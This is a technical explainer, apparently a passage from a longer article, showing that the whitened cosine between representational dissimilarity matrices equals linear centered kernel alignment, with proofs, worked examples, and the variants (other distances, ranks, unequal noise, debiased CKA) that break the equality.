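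All these accuracies also apply only when one of the candidate models generated the data. In practice, all the candidates are usually wrong to some degree, and the whitened cosine then favours the model whose errors lie in the directions measured least precisely, such as the mean distance. That is sensible for finding the model most consistent with the data, but a researcher who cares about how strongly a region separates its conditions overall may want to give the mean more weight.

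## Why is the whitened cosine the same number as linear CKA?

System X (the line) and system Y (the pair of categories) have a whitened cosine of 0.800. Their linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that machine-learning researchers often use to compare network layers, is also 0.800, although its formula contains neither distances nor the noise covariance $\mathbf V$. The two scores are equal for any two systems if the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean distances and $\mathbf V$ is the matrix for noise that is equal and independent across conditions. This equality is an algebraic identity, so it holds even if the noise in the data does not have that form.

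### From activity patterns to linear CKA

Linear CKA is computed from dot products between activity patterns. The dot product of two patterns is the sum, over all channels, of the product of their values. A system's Gram matrix is the K by K table of dot products between the patterns of all K conditions. If $\mathbf B_X$ contains the activity patterns of system X, with one row per condition and one column per channel, the Gram matrix of X is $\mathbf B_X\mathbf B_X^\top$.

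Dot products depend on where each channel has its zero, but distances do not. The cosine between the Gram matrices of X and Y is 0.893. If we add 10 to every value of X, so that the line runs from 10 to 13, the cosine falls to 0.585, although every distance stays the same. To remove this dependence, one first subtracts from each channel its mean over the K conditions. The centring matrix $\mathbf H=\mathbf I-\frac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ does this, where $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of K ones. The centred Gram matrix is

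$$\mathbf G_X=\mathbf H\mathbf B_X\mathbf B_X^\top\mathbf H$$

Multiplying a K by K matrix by $\mathbf H$ on both sides is called double centring. It subtracts the row mean and column mean from each entry and adds back the overall mean, so every row and column sums to zero.

After centring, the four values of X are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and those of Y are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Each system has only one channel, so every entry of its centred Gram matrix is the product of two of these numbers. For X this gives

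| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| **2** | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| **3** | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| **4** | −2.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The matrix for Y contains 0.25 where two conditions belong to the same category and −0.25 everywhere else.

To compare the two matrices, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the linear version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

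$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)=\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_X)^\top\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_Y)$$

Here vec lists the K² entries of a matrix as one vector. Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are statistically independent. Their version allows any kernel, which is a function that scores the similarity of two patterns. The linear version uses the dot product. Many authors also divide HSIC by a constant such as (K−1)², which cancels in CKA.

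Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain linear HSIC in terms of channels. Take the dot product of every centred channel of X with every centred channel of Y, square each one and add them up. The sum equals the HSIC above:

$$\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_X)^\top\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_Y)=\lVert\mathbf B_Y^\top\mathbf H\mathbf B_X\rVert_F^2$$

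The subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Linear HSIC is therefore zero only if no channel of one system covaries with any channel of the other. Y had a whitened cosine of exactly 0 with the rival that groups condition 1 with 3 and condition 2 with 4 because Y's channels are uncorrelated with the rival's.

HSIC grows with the overall strength of the activity. Linear CKA removes this effect by dividing by the lengths of the two matrices, as a cosine does:

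$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}}$$

In the example, the dot product between the two centred channels is 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2. The dot product of each channel with itself is 5 for X and 1 for Y. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{2^2}{5\times 1}=0.800$$

For two systems with one channel each, linear CKA is simply the squared Pearson correlation between the channels, here 0.894².

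Robert and Escoufier introduced the formula for linear CKA in 1976 as the RV coefficient, which compares two tables of data. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh used centred alignment in 2012 in algorithms that learn a kernel from data. Kornblith and colleagues later proposed CKA for comparing neural networks and noted that its linear version equals the RV coefficient. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such scores by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), also notes this.

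### Distances as sums of Gram entries

The proof by Diedrichsen and colleagues begins by writing each distance in terms of the centred Gram matrix. A squared distance expands in the same way as the square of a difference between two numbers. With $g_{ij}$ for the entries of $\mathbf G_X$,

$$d_{ij}=g_{ii}+g_{jj}-g_{ij}-g_{ji}$$

Centring does not change the distances, because it shifts all the patterns by the same amount. For conditions 1 and 4 of X, the formula gives 2.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 9, which is the distance in the RDM.

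Each distance is thus a weighted sum of the K² Gram entries, with two weights of 1, two of −1 and zeros elsewhere. If we put the weights for all D distances into a matrix $\mathbf T$, with one row per pair of conditions and K² columns, then

$$\mathbf d_X=\mathbf T\,\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_X)$$

The entries of $\mathbf T\mathbf T^\top$ are the dot products between the rows of $\mathbf T$. The dot product of a row with itself is 4, because the row has four entries of 1 or −1. The rows for pairs 12 and 13 overlap only at $g_{11}$, where both have a weight of 1, so their dot product is 1. The rows for pairs 12 and 34 do not overlap, so their dot product is 0. These values match the entries of $\mathbf V$, so $\mathbf T\mathbf T^\top = \mathbf V$.

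The contrast matrix $\mathbf C$ shows that this holds for any number of conditions. If $\mathbf c$ is the row of $\mathbf C$ for some pair, written as a column, the weights for that pair form the K by K table $\mathbf c\mathbf c^\top$. The dot product between two such tables is the square of the dot product between the two contrasts. Hence

$$\mathbf T\mathbf T^\top=(\mathbf C\mathbf C^\top)\circ(\mathbf C\mathbf C^\top)=\mathbf V$$

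It remains to recover the Gram matrix from the distances. A symmetric K by K matrix has K(K+1)/2 free entries. Requiring its rows to sum to zero imposes K constraints, which leaves K(K−1)/2, or D, free numbers. Each row of $\mathbf T$, arranged as a table, is itself a symmetric matrix with zero row sums. The D rows are also linearly independent, since all the eigenvalues of $\mathbf V$ are above zero. D independent matrices are enough to build every matrix in a space of D dimensions, so some list $\mathbf w$ of D weights satisfies $\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_X)=\mathbf T^\top\mathbf w$. Multiplying both sides by $\mathbf T$ gives $\mathbf d_X=\mathbf V\mathbf w$, so $\mathbf w=\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_X$ and

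$$\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_X)=\mathbf T^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_X$$

The same holds for Y. The dot product of the two centred Gram matrices is then

$$\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_X)^\top\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_Y)=\mathbf d_X^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf T\mathbf T^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_Y=\mathbf d_X^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_Y$$

The left side is the numerator of linear CKA, and the right side is the numerator of the whitened cosine. Applying the same equation to each system paired with itself shows that the denominators also match, so the two scores are equal.

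Diedrichsen and colleagues give the final equation without the dimension count, which shows why centring is necessary. An uncentred Gram matrix has K more independent entries than there are distances. The extra K numbers describe where the patterns lie relative to the origin, and an RDM does not contain that information.

### Why the noise leads to the same matrix

The matrix $\mathbf V$ has appeared both as the covariance of noisy distances and as $\mathbf T\mathbf T^\top$, which was derived without considering noise. Diedrichsen and colleagues explain the connection through the errors of the Gram entries. If the true patterns are all zero and the noise is equal and independent across conditions, the errors of different entries of the uncentred Gram matrix are uncorrelated, counting $g_{ij}$ and $g_{ji}$ as one entry. Distances 12 and 13 then have correlated errors because both contain $g_{11}$,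 while distances 12 and 34 have uncorrelated errors because they share no entry.

The correlations in $\mathbf V$ arise when we turn dot products into distances, and whitening removes them. For Gaussian noise, the error of a diagonal Gram entry has twice the variance of the error of an off-diagonal entry. But each off-diagonal value occurs twice in the matrix, so it counts twice in the dot product between two Gram matrices. These two effects balance, so the noise is equally strong in every direction of the space of symmetric matrices. Double centring removes some of these directions and leaves the noise equal in the rest. An ordinary cosine between centred Gram matrices therefore already weights every direction correctly for this kind of noise, while a cosine between distances needs whitening to get the same weighting.

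### A second proof by double centring

One can also get from distances to the Gram matrix without using $\mathbf T$ or $\mathbf V$. Write $\mathbf D_X$, in bold, for the full K by K RDM of system X, including the zeros on its diagonal. Each of its entries is $g_{ii}+g_{jj}-2g_{ij}$. The term $g_{ii}$ is constant along each row and $g_{jj}$ is constant down each column, so double centring removes both. Only the last term remains, which gives

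$$\mathbf G_X=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf H\mathbf D_X\mathbf H$$

Classical multidimensional scaling uses this formula to turn a table of distances into a map. We can check the formula on conditions 1 and 4 of X, which are a distance of 9 apart. The means of row 1 and column 4 are both 3.5, and the mean of the whole table is 2.5. Double centring gives 9 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 2.5 = 4.5, and multiplying by −½ gives −2.25, which matches the entry in the Gram matrix above.

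The factor −½ cancels in a cosine, so linear CKA is also the cosine between two double-centred RDMs. Multiplying out the centring gives a formula that uses only sums of distances. Let $r_i^X$ be the sum of the distances from condition i to all the others in system X, and let $t_X$ be the sum of all D distances, with the same notation for Y. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)=\frac12\,\mathbf d_X^\top\mathbf d_Y-\frac1{2K}\sum_{i=1}^K r_i^X r_i^Y+\frac1{K^2}\,t_X t_Y$$

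In X, the row sums are 14, 6, 6 and 14, and the total over pairs is 20. In Y, every row sum is 2 and the total is 4. With K = 4, the terms are

| Term | X with Y | X with X | Y with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the dot product of the RDM vectors | 9 | 58 | 2 |
| Product of row sums, divided by 2K and subtracted | −10 | −58 | −2 |
| Product of totals, divided by K² | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| HSIC | 4 | 25 | 1 |

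So the score is

$$\frac{9-10+5}{\sqrt{25\times 1}}=0.800$$

The three HSIC values match the totals that came from dividing the components of each RDM by the eigenvalues of $\mathbf V$.

The row-sum formula gives $\mathbf d_X^\top\mathbf V^{-1}\mathbf d_Y$ for any two RDMs, so we can read $\mathbf V^{-1}$ from its coefficients. The entries of $\mathbf V^{-1}$ take only three different values.

| Two pairs of conditions | Entry of $\mathbf V^{-1}$ | K = 4 | K = 40 |
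|---|---|---|---|
| Are the same pair | 1/2 − 1/K + 1/K² | 0.3125 | 0.4756 |
| Share one condition | −1/(2K) + 1/K² | −0.0625 | −0.0119 |
| Share no condition | 1/K² | 0.0625 | 0.0006 |

With 40 conditions, each entry off the diagonal is small, but the 76 entries in each row for pairs that share a condition add up to −0.90, almost twice the size of the diagonal entry. Setting these entries to zero would leave something close to the ordinary cosine.

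### Double centring keeps the mean distance

Double centring an RDM has a different effect from the centring in the Pearson correlation. The Pearson correlation subtracts a single mean from the D entries above the diagonal, which removes the difference between Y and Z, whose six distances are those of Y plus 1. Double centring operates on the full table, whose diagonal stays at zero when the other entries increase. Adding 1 to every off-diagonal entry therefore adds ½ $\mathbf H$ to the centred Gram matrix. HSIC is 1.5 for Y with Z and 2.75 for Z with itself, so their linear CKA is 1.5/√2.75 = 0.905, the same as the whitened cosine found earlier.

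To compute the whitened Pearson correlation, we subtract the mean distance from the off-diagonal entries, leave the diagonal at zero, and then apply the row-sum formula. The formula's last term disappears because the entries now sum to zero. For X and Y this gives 2.33/√(16.67 × 0.67) = 0.700, as before.

### Whitening without inverting V

The row-sum formula makes whitening practical for large sets of conditions because it needs only the two RDMs, their row sums and their totals. It avoids storing and inverting $\mathbf V$, which has about 17.5 million entries for 92 images and about 250 billion for 1,000 images. At the usual eight bytes per number, the larger matrix would take up two terabytes. The rsatoolbox documentation describes the whitened cosine as exactly equivalent to linear CKA, and the package uses this equivalence to compute its whitened scores faster.

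If the activity patterns are available and the systems have fewer channels than conditions, comparing the channels takes even less computation. For two layers with 512 channels each, measured on 50,000 images, each RDM contains 1.25 billion distances. The numerator of linear CKA requires only the 512 by 512 table of dot products between the two layers' centred channels.

The same shortcut works for the whitened unbiased cosine (WUC) if the noise is equal and independent across conditions. One can put crossvalidated distances into the row-sum formula, including any that are negative. Diedrichsen and colleagues give an equivalent calculation from the patterns, which replaces each Gram matrix by an average of products between different partitions:

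$$\tilde{\mathbf G}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_m\sum_{n\neq m}\frac{\mathbf H\hat{\mathbf B}_m\hat{\mathbf B}_n^\top\mathbf H}{P}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf B}_m$ is the table of patterns measured in partition $m$. The result is no longer ordinary linear CKA, but the same algebra removes $\mathbf V$.

The shortcut also helps with models that have adjustable parts. A researcher might predict a brain region's RDM as a weighted sum of the RDMs of several network layers and look for the best weights. For this, Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend minimising the whitened squared difference between the data and the prediction. Because the map between distances and centred Gram matrices is linear,

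$$(\mathbf d_X-\mathbf d_Y)^\top\mathbf V^{-1}(\mathbf d_X-\mathbf d_Y)=\lVert\mathbf G_X-\mathbf G_Y\rVert_F^2$$

For X and Y, both sides equal 25 + 1 − 2 × 4 = 18. An ordinary least-squares fit to the centred Gram matrix therefore gives the same weights as a whitened fit to the RDM.

### Who found the equality

The mathematics behind the second proof predates the whitened cosine. In 2013, Sejdinovic and colleagues showed that distance covariance, a measure of statistical dependence that uses double-centred tables of distances, is equivalent to HSIC with suitable kernels. They were working on hypothesis testing, not on comparing brains or networks.

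In 2020, Diedrichsen and colleagues noticed that the whitened cosine between RDMs of ordinary distances was the same as linear CKA, an existing score. They therefore described the WUC as a version of linear CKA and the RV coefficient that noise does not bias.

The result spread slowly. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, described linear CKA and representational similarity analysis as closely related methods that essentially compare Gram matrices. At least some machine-learning researchers knew of the result by 2023, when *System identification of neural systems*, which uses CKA to compare networks, cited Diedrichsen and colleagues for the equivalence, under certain conditions, between linear CKA and a whitened comparison of RDMs.

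In *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, Williams (2024) uses double centring to show that RSA and CKA become largely equivalent once RDMs are mean-centred. The paper describes this connection as apparently overlooked by researchers who study neural representations. A short version from 2025, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, calls it "overlooked, or at least underappreciated" and credits Sejdinovic and colleagues with essentially identical results. The short version cites Diedrichsen and colleagues only for statistical methods that CKA users could adopt. But they had already proved the equality for linear CKA, so "underappreciated" is the fairer description.

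Williams's version needs no model of noise, and it covers nonlinear kernels. If $k_{ij}$ is the similarity that a kernel assigns to conditions i and j, we can define the squared distance between them as $k_{ii}+k_{jj}-2k_{ij}$. The cosine between the double-centred matrices of these squared distances then equals CKA with that kernel. For a Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical patterns and falls towards 0 as they move apart, the squared distance is $2-2k_{ij}$. This squared distance grows with the Euclidean distance but levels off at 2, so it preserves differences among close neighbours and shrinks differences among distant conditions.

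Williams also uses an example with three conditions to show what centring changes. The ordinary cosine between the RDMs is about 1/3, while linear CKA is 0. This happens, for example, when the conditions have the values 0, 1 and 2 in one system and 0, 1 and 0 in the other. The two sets of values are uncorrelated, but the RDM vectors, (1, 4, 1) and (1, 0, 1), have a cosine of 1/3, which is the lowest possible for three conditions. Williams regards this lower limit as an argument for centring but leaves open whether centring is always desirable.

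Double centring and whitening lead to the same comparison. A neuroscientist can therefore justify it as a correction for correlated errors, and a machine-learning researcher as a way to make dot products independent of the origin.

The equality also lets theorems proved in one field be applied in the other. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study the squared difference between centred Gram matrices, averaged over all pairs of inputs. They prove that this quantity has an unbiased estimator based on a random sample of inputs and neurons, and that CKA has no such estimator. Under mild assumptions, the estimation error shrinks as the numbers of sampled inputs and neurons grow, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input space. Using Williams's proposition, they extend these results to double-centred RDMs of squared Euclidean distances.

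## Which changes to the method break the equality?

The whitened cosine equals linear CKA when five conditions hold:

- The RDMs contain squared Euclidean distances.
- The distances come straight from the patterns that also produce the Gram matrices, without crossvalidation.
- $\mathbf V$ is the matrix for noise that is equal and independent across conditions.
- The RDMs include all D pairs of conditions.
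- The comparator is a cosine, so it does not subtract the mean distance.

Many analyses depart from at least one of these. For example, the study of monkeys and people used correlation distances and the Pearson correlation. Changing one thing at a time gives the following scores for X (the line) and Y (the pair of categories).

| Change | Score | Is it the linear CKA of some set of patterns? |
|---|---|---|
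| None | 0.800 | Yes, of X and Y |
| Unsquared distances | 0.832 | Yes, of rearranged patterns |
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 1 | 0.772 | Yes, of rearranged patterns |
| Ranks in place of distances | 0.916 | Yes here, but not always |
| Noise variance doubled for condition 4 | 0.776 | Only in a weighted form |
| Pair 14 left out | 0.829 | No |
| Mean distance subtracted | 0.700 | No |

### Other distances

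The proof by double centring works for any symmetric table $\mathbf D$ with zeros on its diagonal, so the whitened cosine between two such tables always equals the cosine between their matrices $-\tfrac12\mathbf H\mathbf D\mathbf H$. These matrices are centred Gram matrices of actual patterns only if they have no negative eigenvalues. For a Gram matrix $\mathbf G$ and any list of weights $\mathbf a$, the number $\mathbf a^\top\mathbf G\mathbf a$ is the squared length of a weighted sum of patterns, which cannot be negative.

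Unsquared Euclidean distances always pass this test, as Schoenberg proved in the 1930s. For X, they are 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 4 and 9. The points (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1) have 1, 2 and 3 as their squared distances, so 0.832 is the linear CKA between these points and Y. This value is also the square of the distance correlation, a measure of dependence that Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in 2007.

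Unlike linear CKA, the version with unsquared distances responds to nonlinear relationships. If one system has the values 0, 1 and 2 and the other has 0, 1 and 0, the second set depends on the first, but linear CKA is 0, while the version with unsquared distances is 0.316.

The correlation distance leads back to linear CKA by another route. Take the pattern $\mathbf b_i$, subtract its mean over the P channels and divide by the length of what remains. The standardised pattern $\mathbf z_i$ has length 1, and the dot product of two such patterns is their Pearson correlation $r_{ij}$. Therefore

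$$\lVert\mathbf z_i-\mathbf z_j\rVert^2=1+1-2r_{ij}=2(1-r_{ij})$$

The correlation distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between standardised patterns, and the half cancels in a cosine. With correlation distances, the whitened cosine is thus the linear CKA of patterns standardised across channels. (X and Y have one channel each, so their correlation distances are undefined.)

Standardising each pattern, as correlation distance does, changes the measured distances between patterns. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of 0, although their squared Euclidean distance is 14. Adding 10 to the first channel of both raises the correlation distance to 0.010 but does not change the Euclidean distance. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that comparisons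 based on correlation are also sensitive to rotations of the data, which do not affect linear CKA.

With a Gaussian kernel, $k_{ij}=\exp(-d_{ij}/\ell)$, the lengthscale ℓ determines how soon the new distances, $2-2k_{ij}$, level off as the old distances $d_{ij}$ grow. When ℓ is very large, the new distances are nearly proportional to the old ones and the score for X and Y stays at 0.800. The score is 0.837 at ℓ = 10 and 0.772 at ℓ = 1. As ℓ approaches 0, all the conditions in X become equally distant and the score falls to 0.577.

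Williams relates this kernel to topological RSA, which keeps information about which conditions are neighbours and discards some of the finer geometry. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023), by Lin and Kriegeskorte, defines the transformation that topological RSA applies to an RDM. The transformation sets distances below a lower bound to 0 and those above an upper bound to 1, and maps those in between linearly from 0 to 1.

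The two transformations have similar shapes, but only the Gaussian one always gives distances that some set of patterns could have. The other, with bounds of 1 and 4 on the squared distances, turns X into (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The distance is now 0 between conditions 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, but 1 between conditions 1 and 3. No set of patterns has these distances, so the result is not a CKA between patterns, although the double-centring formula still gives a number.

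### Ranks

Ranks also form a symmetric table, so one can use them in the row-sum formula, which gives 0.916 for X and Y. Neither double-centred matrix has a negative eigenvalue here, so 0.916 is the linear CKA of two real sets of patterns, though not of X and Y themselves.

Other ranks fail the test. Four conditions at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2.1, 0) and (1, 1.2) have these squared distances:

| Pair of conditions | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
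|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 4.41 | 2.44 | 1.21 | 1.44 | 2.65 |
| Rank | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If the ranks were squared distances, conditions 1 and 3 would be √6 ≈ 2.449 apart, but the route through condition 2 would be only 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 long, which violates the triangle inequality. Adding a large enough constant to every rank would remove the negative eigenvalue but also change the score.

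None of this turns Spearman's correlation into a CKA. Spearman's correlation subtracts the mean rank and leaves out $\mathbf V$, and its value for X and Y is 0.671. Kendall's tau-a counts pairs of entries whose order agrees, rather than comparing K by K Gram matrices. Neither is a function of linear CKA, because replacing distances with their square roots leaves both rank correlations unchanged but changes the CKA score from 0.800 to 0.832. Williams sets rank correlations aside as difficult to analyse mathematically.

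Subtracting the mean rank and then whitening would give 0.783, but the usual justification for whitening would not apply. $\mathbf V$ describes the errors of squared distances, and ranking changes those errors in a way that depends on how close together the distances are.

### Whitening the channels

The equality still holds if an analyst whitens the channels with their noise covariance before computing both scores. The whitened cosine of the resulting Mahalanobis distances equals the linear CKA of the whitened patterns.

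One can instead whiten with the covariance of the responses themselves, so that every combination of channels varies equally across conditions. Linear CKA then turns into a summary of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the third method in the title of Williams's 2024 paper. CCA looks for the combination of channels in each system that correlates most strongly with a combination in the other, then for the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $\rho_k$ are these correlations and $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the numbers of independent channels,

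$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{whitened}}=\frac{\sum_k\rho_k^2}{\sqrt{p_X\,p_Y}}$$

When X and Y have one channel each, whitening the channels leaves linear CKA at 0.800. Suppose X also has a second, very weak channel with the values 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.1, which is uncorrelated with both X's first channel and Y. Ordinary linear CKA remains 0.800 because the new channel contributes almost nothing to the distances. After whitening, the new channel counts as much as the first, and the score drops to 0.566.

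The whitened score cannot distinguish between systems with K − 1 independent channels. Such a system can separate every condition from every other, and whitening makes all its distances equal, so any two such systems score exactly 1.

### Unequal noise, missing pairs and the mean

The equality also holds when noise is correlated across conditions, provided that all conditions have the same noise variance and every pair has the same noise correlation. The shared part of the noise then cancels in the differences between patterns, and $\mathbf V$ changes only in scale.

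For other noise, $\mathbf V$ depends on the noise covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma_K$ between conditions, and the same proof shows that the whitened cosine equals a weighted linear CKA. This version multiplies each table of patterns by $\boldsymbol\Sigma_K^{-1/2}$ and replaces the ordinary centring with removal of the part of each channel that lies along $\boldsymbol\Sigma_K^{-1/2}\mathbf 1$. When the noise is independent but unequal, this gives condition $i$ a weight of $1/\sigma_i^2$ and centres each channel on its weighted mean.

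When each system has one channel, the result is the squared weighted correlation between the two channels. Doubling the noise variance of condition 4 halves its weight, which lowers the score for X and Y from 0.800 to 0.776. If the noise also differs between partitions, Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend computing distances from each pair of partitions and averaging them with weights that reflect their precision.

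Leaving out the distance between a pair of conditions breaks the equality because the remaining distances no longer determine the Gram matrix. For example, an analyst might drop the distance between conditions 1 and 4 and delete the matching row and column of $\mathbf V$. Inverting the smaller matrix is then equivalent to filling in each missing distance with the value that gives the centred Gram matrix the smallest Frobenius norm. For X this value is 1.8, although the true distance is 9, and no arrangement of four points has the resulting set of distances. The score rises to 0.829.

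Subtracting the mean distance $\bar d_X$ gives the whitened Pearson correlation, 0.700 in the example. This replaces the Gram matrix $\mathbf G_X$ with $\mathbf G_X-\tfrac12\bar d_X\mathbf H$. The new matrix has trace zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero, and some are negative unless all are zero. The whitened Pearson correlation is therefore never a linear CKA between patterns. It can also be negative, whereas linear CKA is always at least zero. For example, Y and the rival that groups condition 1 with 3 and condition 2 with 4 have a linear CKA of 0 and a whitened Pearson correlation of −0.5.

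### Two corrections that share a name

The equality also requires ordinary distances, the last of the five conditions to vary. The whitened unbiased cosine (WUC) uses crossvalidated distances instead, which require repeated measurements. Machine-learning researchers also use a "debiased" or "unbiased" CKA, which requires no repeats and corrects a different error.

With many channels, noise that turns Y's RDM into that of system Z lowers its linear CKA with the true Y to about 0.905 but leaves the WUC close to 1. When the noise is equal and independent across conditions, the numerator of the WUC is

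$$\mathrm{HSIC}_{\mathrm{rep}}(X,Y)=\mathrm{vec}(\tilde{\mathbf G}_X)^\top\mathrm{vec}(\mathbf G_Y)$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf G}_X$ averages products of patterns from different partitions and Y is a noiseless model.

Debiased CKA addresses the fact that a few conditions stand in for many. An experimenter who shows 92 images usually cares about images in general, and a small sample makes unrelated systems look alike. For two systems with independent random activity, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the approximate value of ordinary linear CKA as

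$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+K/P_X)(1+K/P_Y)}}$$

With 100 conditions and 1,000 channels in each system, this is 0.91, even though the systems are unrelated. Random patterns over many channels are all about equally far apart, so the entries within each RDM are nearly equal, and the two RDMs agree in their mean distance.

Song and colleagues published an estimator in 2012 that removes this effect. Let $\mathbf A_X$ be the uncentred Gram matrix of X with its diagonal set to zero, and $\mathbf A_Y$ the same for Y. Then

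$$\mathrm{HSIC}_S(X,Y)=\frac{1}{K(K-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf A_X\mathbf A_Y)-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf A_X\mathbf A_Y\mathbf 1}{K-2}+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf A_X\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathbf A_Y\mathbf 1)}{(K-1)(K-2)}\right]$$

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Debiased CKA replaces all three HSIC terms in the CKA formula with this quantity.

The estimator has a simple meaning in terms of RDMs. Murphy and colleagues print an equivalent form, due to Székely and Rizzo, which adjusts the off-diagonal entries until every row sums to zero while the diagonal stays at zero. The adjustment removes everything of the form $a_i+a_j$, and that includes the mean distance and the part that describes how far each condition lies from the rest. What survives is the remaining pattern of pairs, the component of an RDM for which $\mathbf V$ has the eigenvalue 2. Debiased linear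 CKA is therefore the ordinary cosine between the remaining patterns of two RDMs. For X and Y it is

$$\frac{4.67}{\sqrt{17.33\times1.33}}=0.971$$

Debiased CKA gives no weight to the other two components, which the ordinary whitened cosine only down-weights. It needs at least four conditions because the remaining pattern has K(K−3)/2 dimensions, which is zero for three conditions. With four conditions the pattern has only two dimensions, so 0.971 would be weak evidence of similarity in a real study. Debiased CKA also can't distinguish Y from Z, and it can be negative.

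### What debiasing changes in practice

Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with fMRI recordings from three people who saw 720 images, and with magnetic recordings (MEG) from three people who saw 1,854. As controls, they either replaced the brain data with random numbers or shuffled the images so that the rows no longer matched. Ordinary CKA was high for random data. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the images in the correct order than with them shuffled, and for MEG there was no difference.

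Debiased CKA was about zero in both controls and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI data. Only the debiased scores showed the expected pattern, with early visual regions matching early layers and later regions matching later layers. The debiased scores showed no alignment for the MEG data, but Murphy and colleagues thought better preprocessing or more data might change that.

These controls show that debiased CKA gives the right answer when two systems are unrelated. Chun and colleagues object that this does not make it independent of the number of channels when the systems are related. The random systems score zero because the estimator corrects for the sampling of conditions. If the recorded neurons are themselves a sample from a larger population, the estimator still gives too low a value:

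$$\mathrm{E}(\mathrm{CKA}_S)\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{P_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{P_Y}\right)}}$$

The formula assumes that every neuron varies equally. In it, $\gamma$ measures how many dimensions the full representation occupies. It is the square of the sum of the centred Gram matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares, as the numbers of conditions and neurons go to infinity. With $\gamma = 300$ and 200 recorded neurons per system, two populations with a true CKA of 1 would score about 0.40.

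The error arises in the denominator, where HSIC compares a system with itself and so multiplies each neuron by itself. Chun and colleagues leave those products out. In a form that Xiong and colleagues give, the corrected self-comparison averages over all pairs of different channels:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_C(X,X)=\frac{1}{P(P-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\mathrm{HSIC}_S(\mathbf x_p,\mathbf x_q)$$

Here $\mathbf x_p$ is the column of responses in channel p. The numerator needs no such correction when the two systems have different neurons, but it does when an experimenter compares the same neurons' responses across two presentations.

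Chun and colleagues tested this on electrode recordings from three visual regions (V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex) of two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one region of one animal into two sets, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA fell well short of 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate came close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimate was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for inferior temporal cortex. When they compared V4 and inferior temporal cortex with network layers, ordinary and debiased CKA had not levelled off even with all the electrodes.

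When all of a network layer's units are available, channel sampling matters only if the layer is used to represent a wider population of units.

### When repeats are still necessary

All these corrections leave out products of a sample with itself, but they differ in which products they omit.

| Score | Products left out | Repeats needed |
|---|---|---|
| WUC | Same partition twice | Yes |
| Debiased CKA | Same condition twice | No |
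| Chun and colleagues' CKA | Same condition twice; in self-comparisons, also same channel twice | No |

Debiased CKA also removes the bias from noise that is independent across conditions, even when some conditions are noisier than others, because that bias has the form $a_i+a_j$. It does not remove the bias from noise that is correlated between conditions. If a recording contained only the correlated noise that Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated, its debiased CKA with Y would approach 0.866 as the number of channels grew, while the expected numerator of the WUC would be zero.

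The WUC and debiased CKA differ even when the data contain no noise. Crossvalidation then changes nothing, so the WUC equals ordinary linear CKA, which is 0.800 for X and Y, while debiased CKA is 0.971. The appropriate score depends on whether the conditions are a sample from a larger set. Five finger movements can be the whole set of interest, in which case there is no sampling error to correct, but a few hundred photographs are usually a sample.

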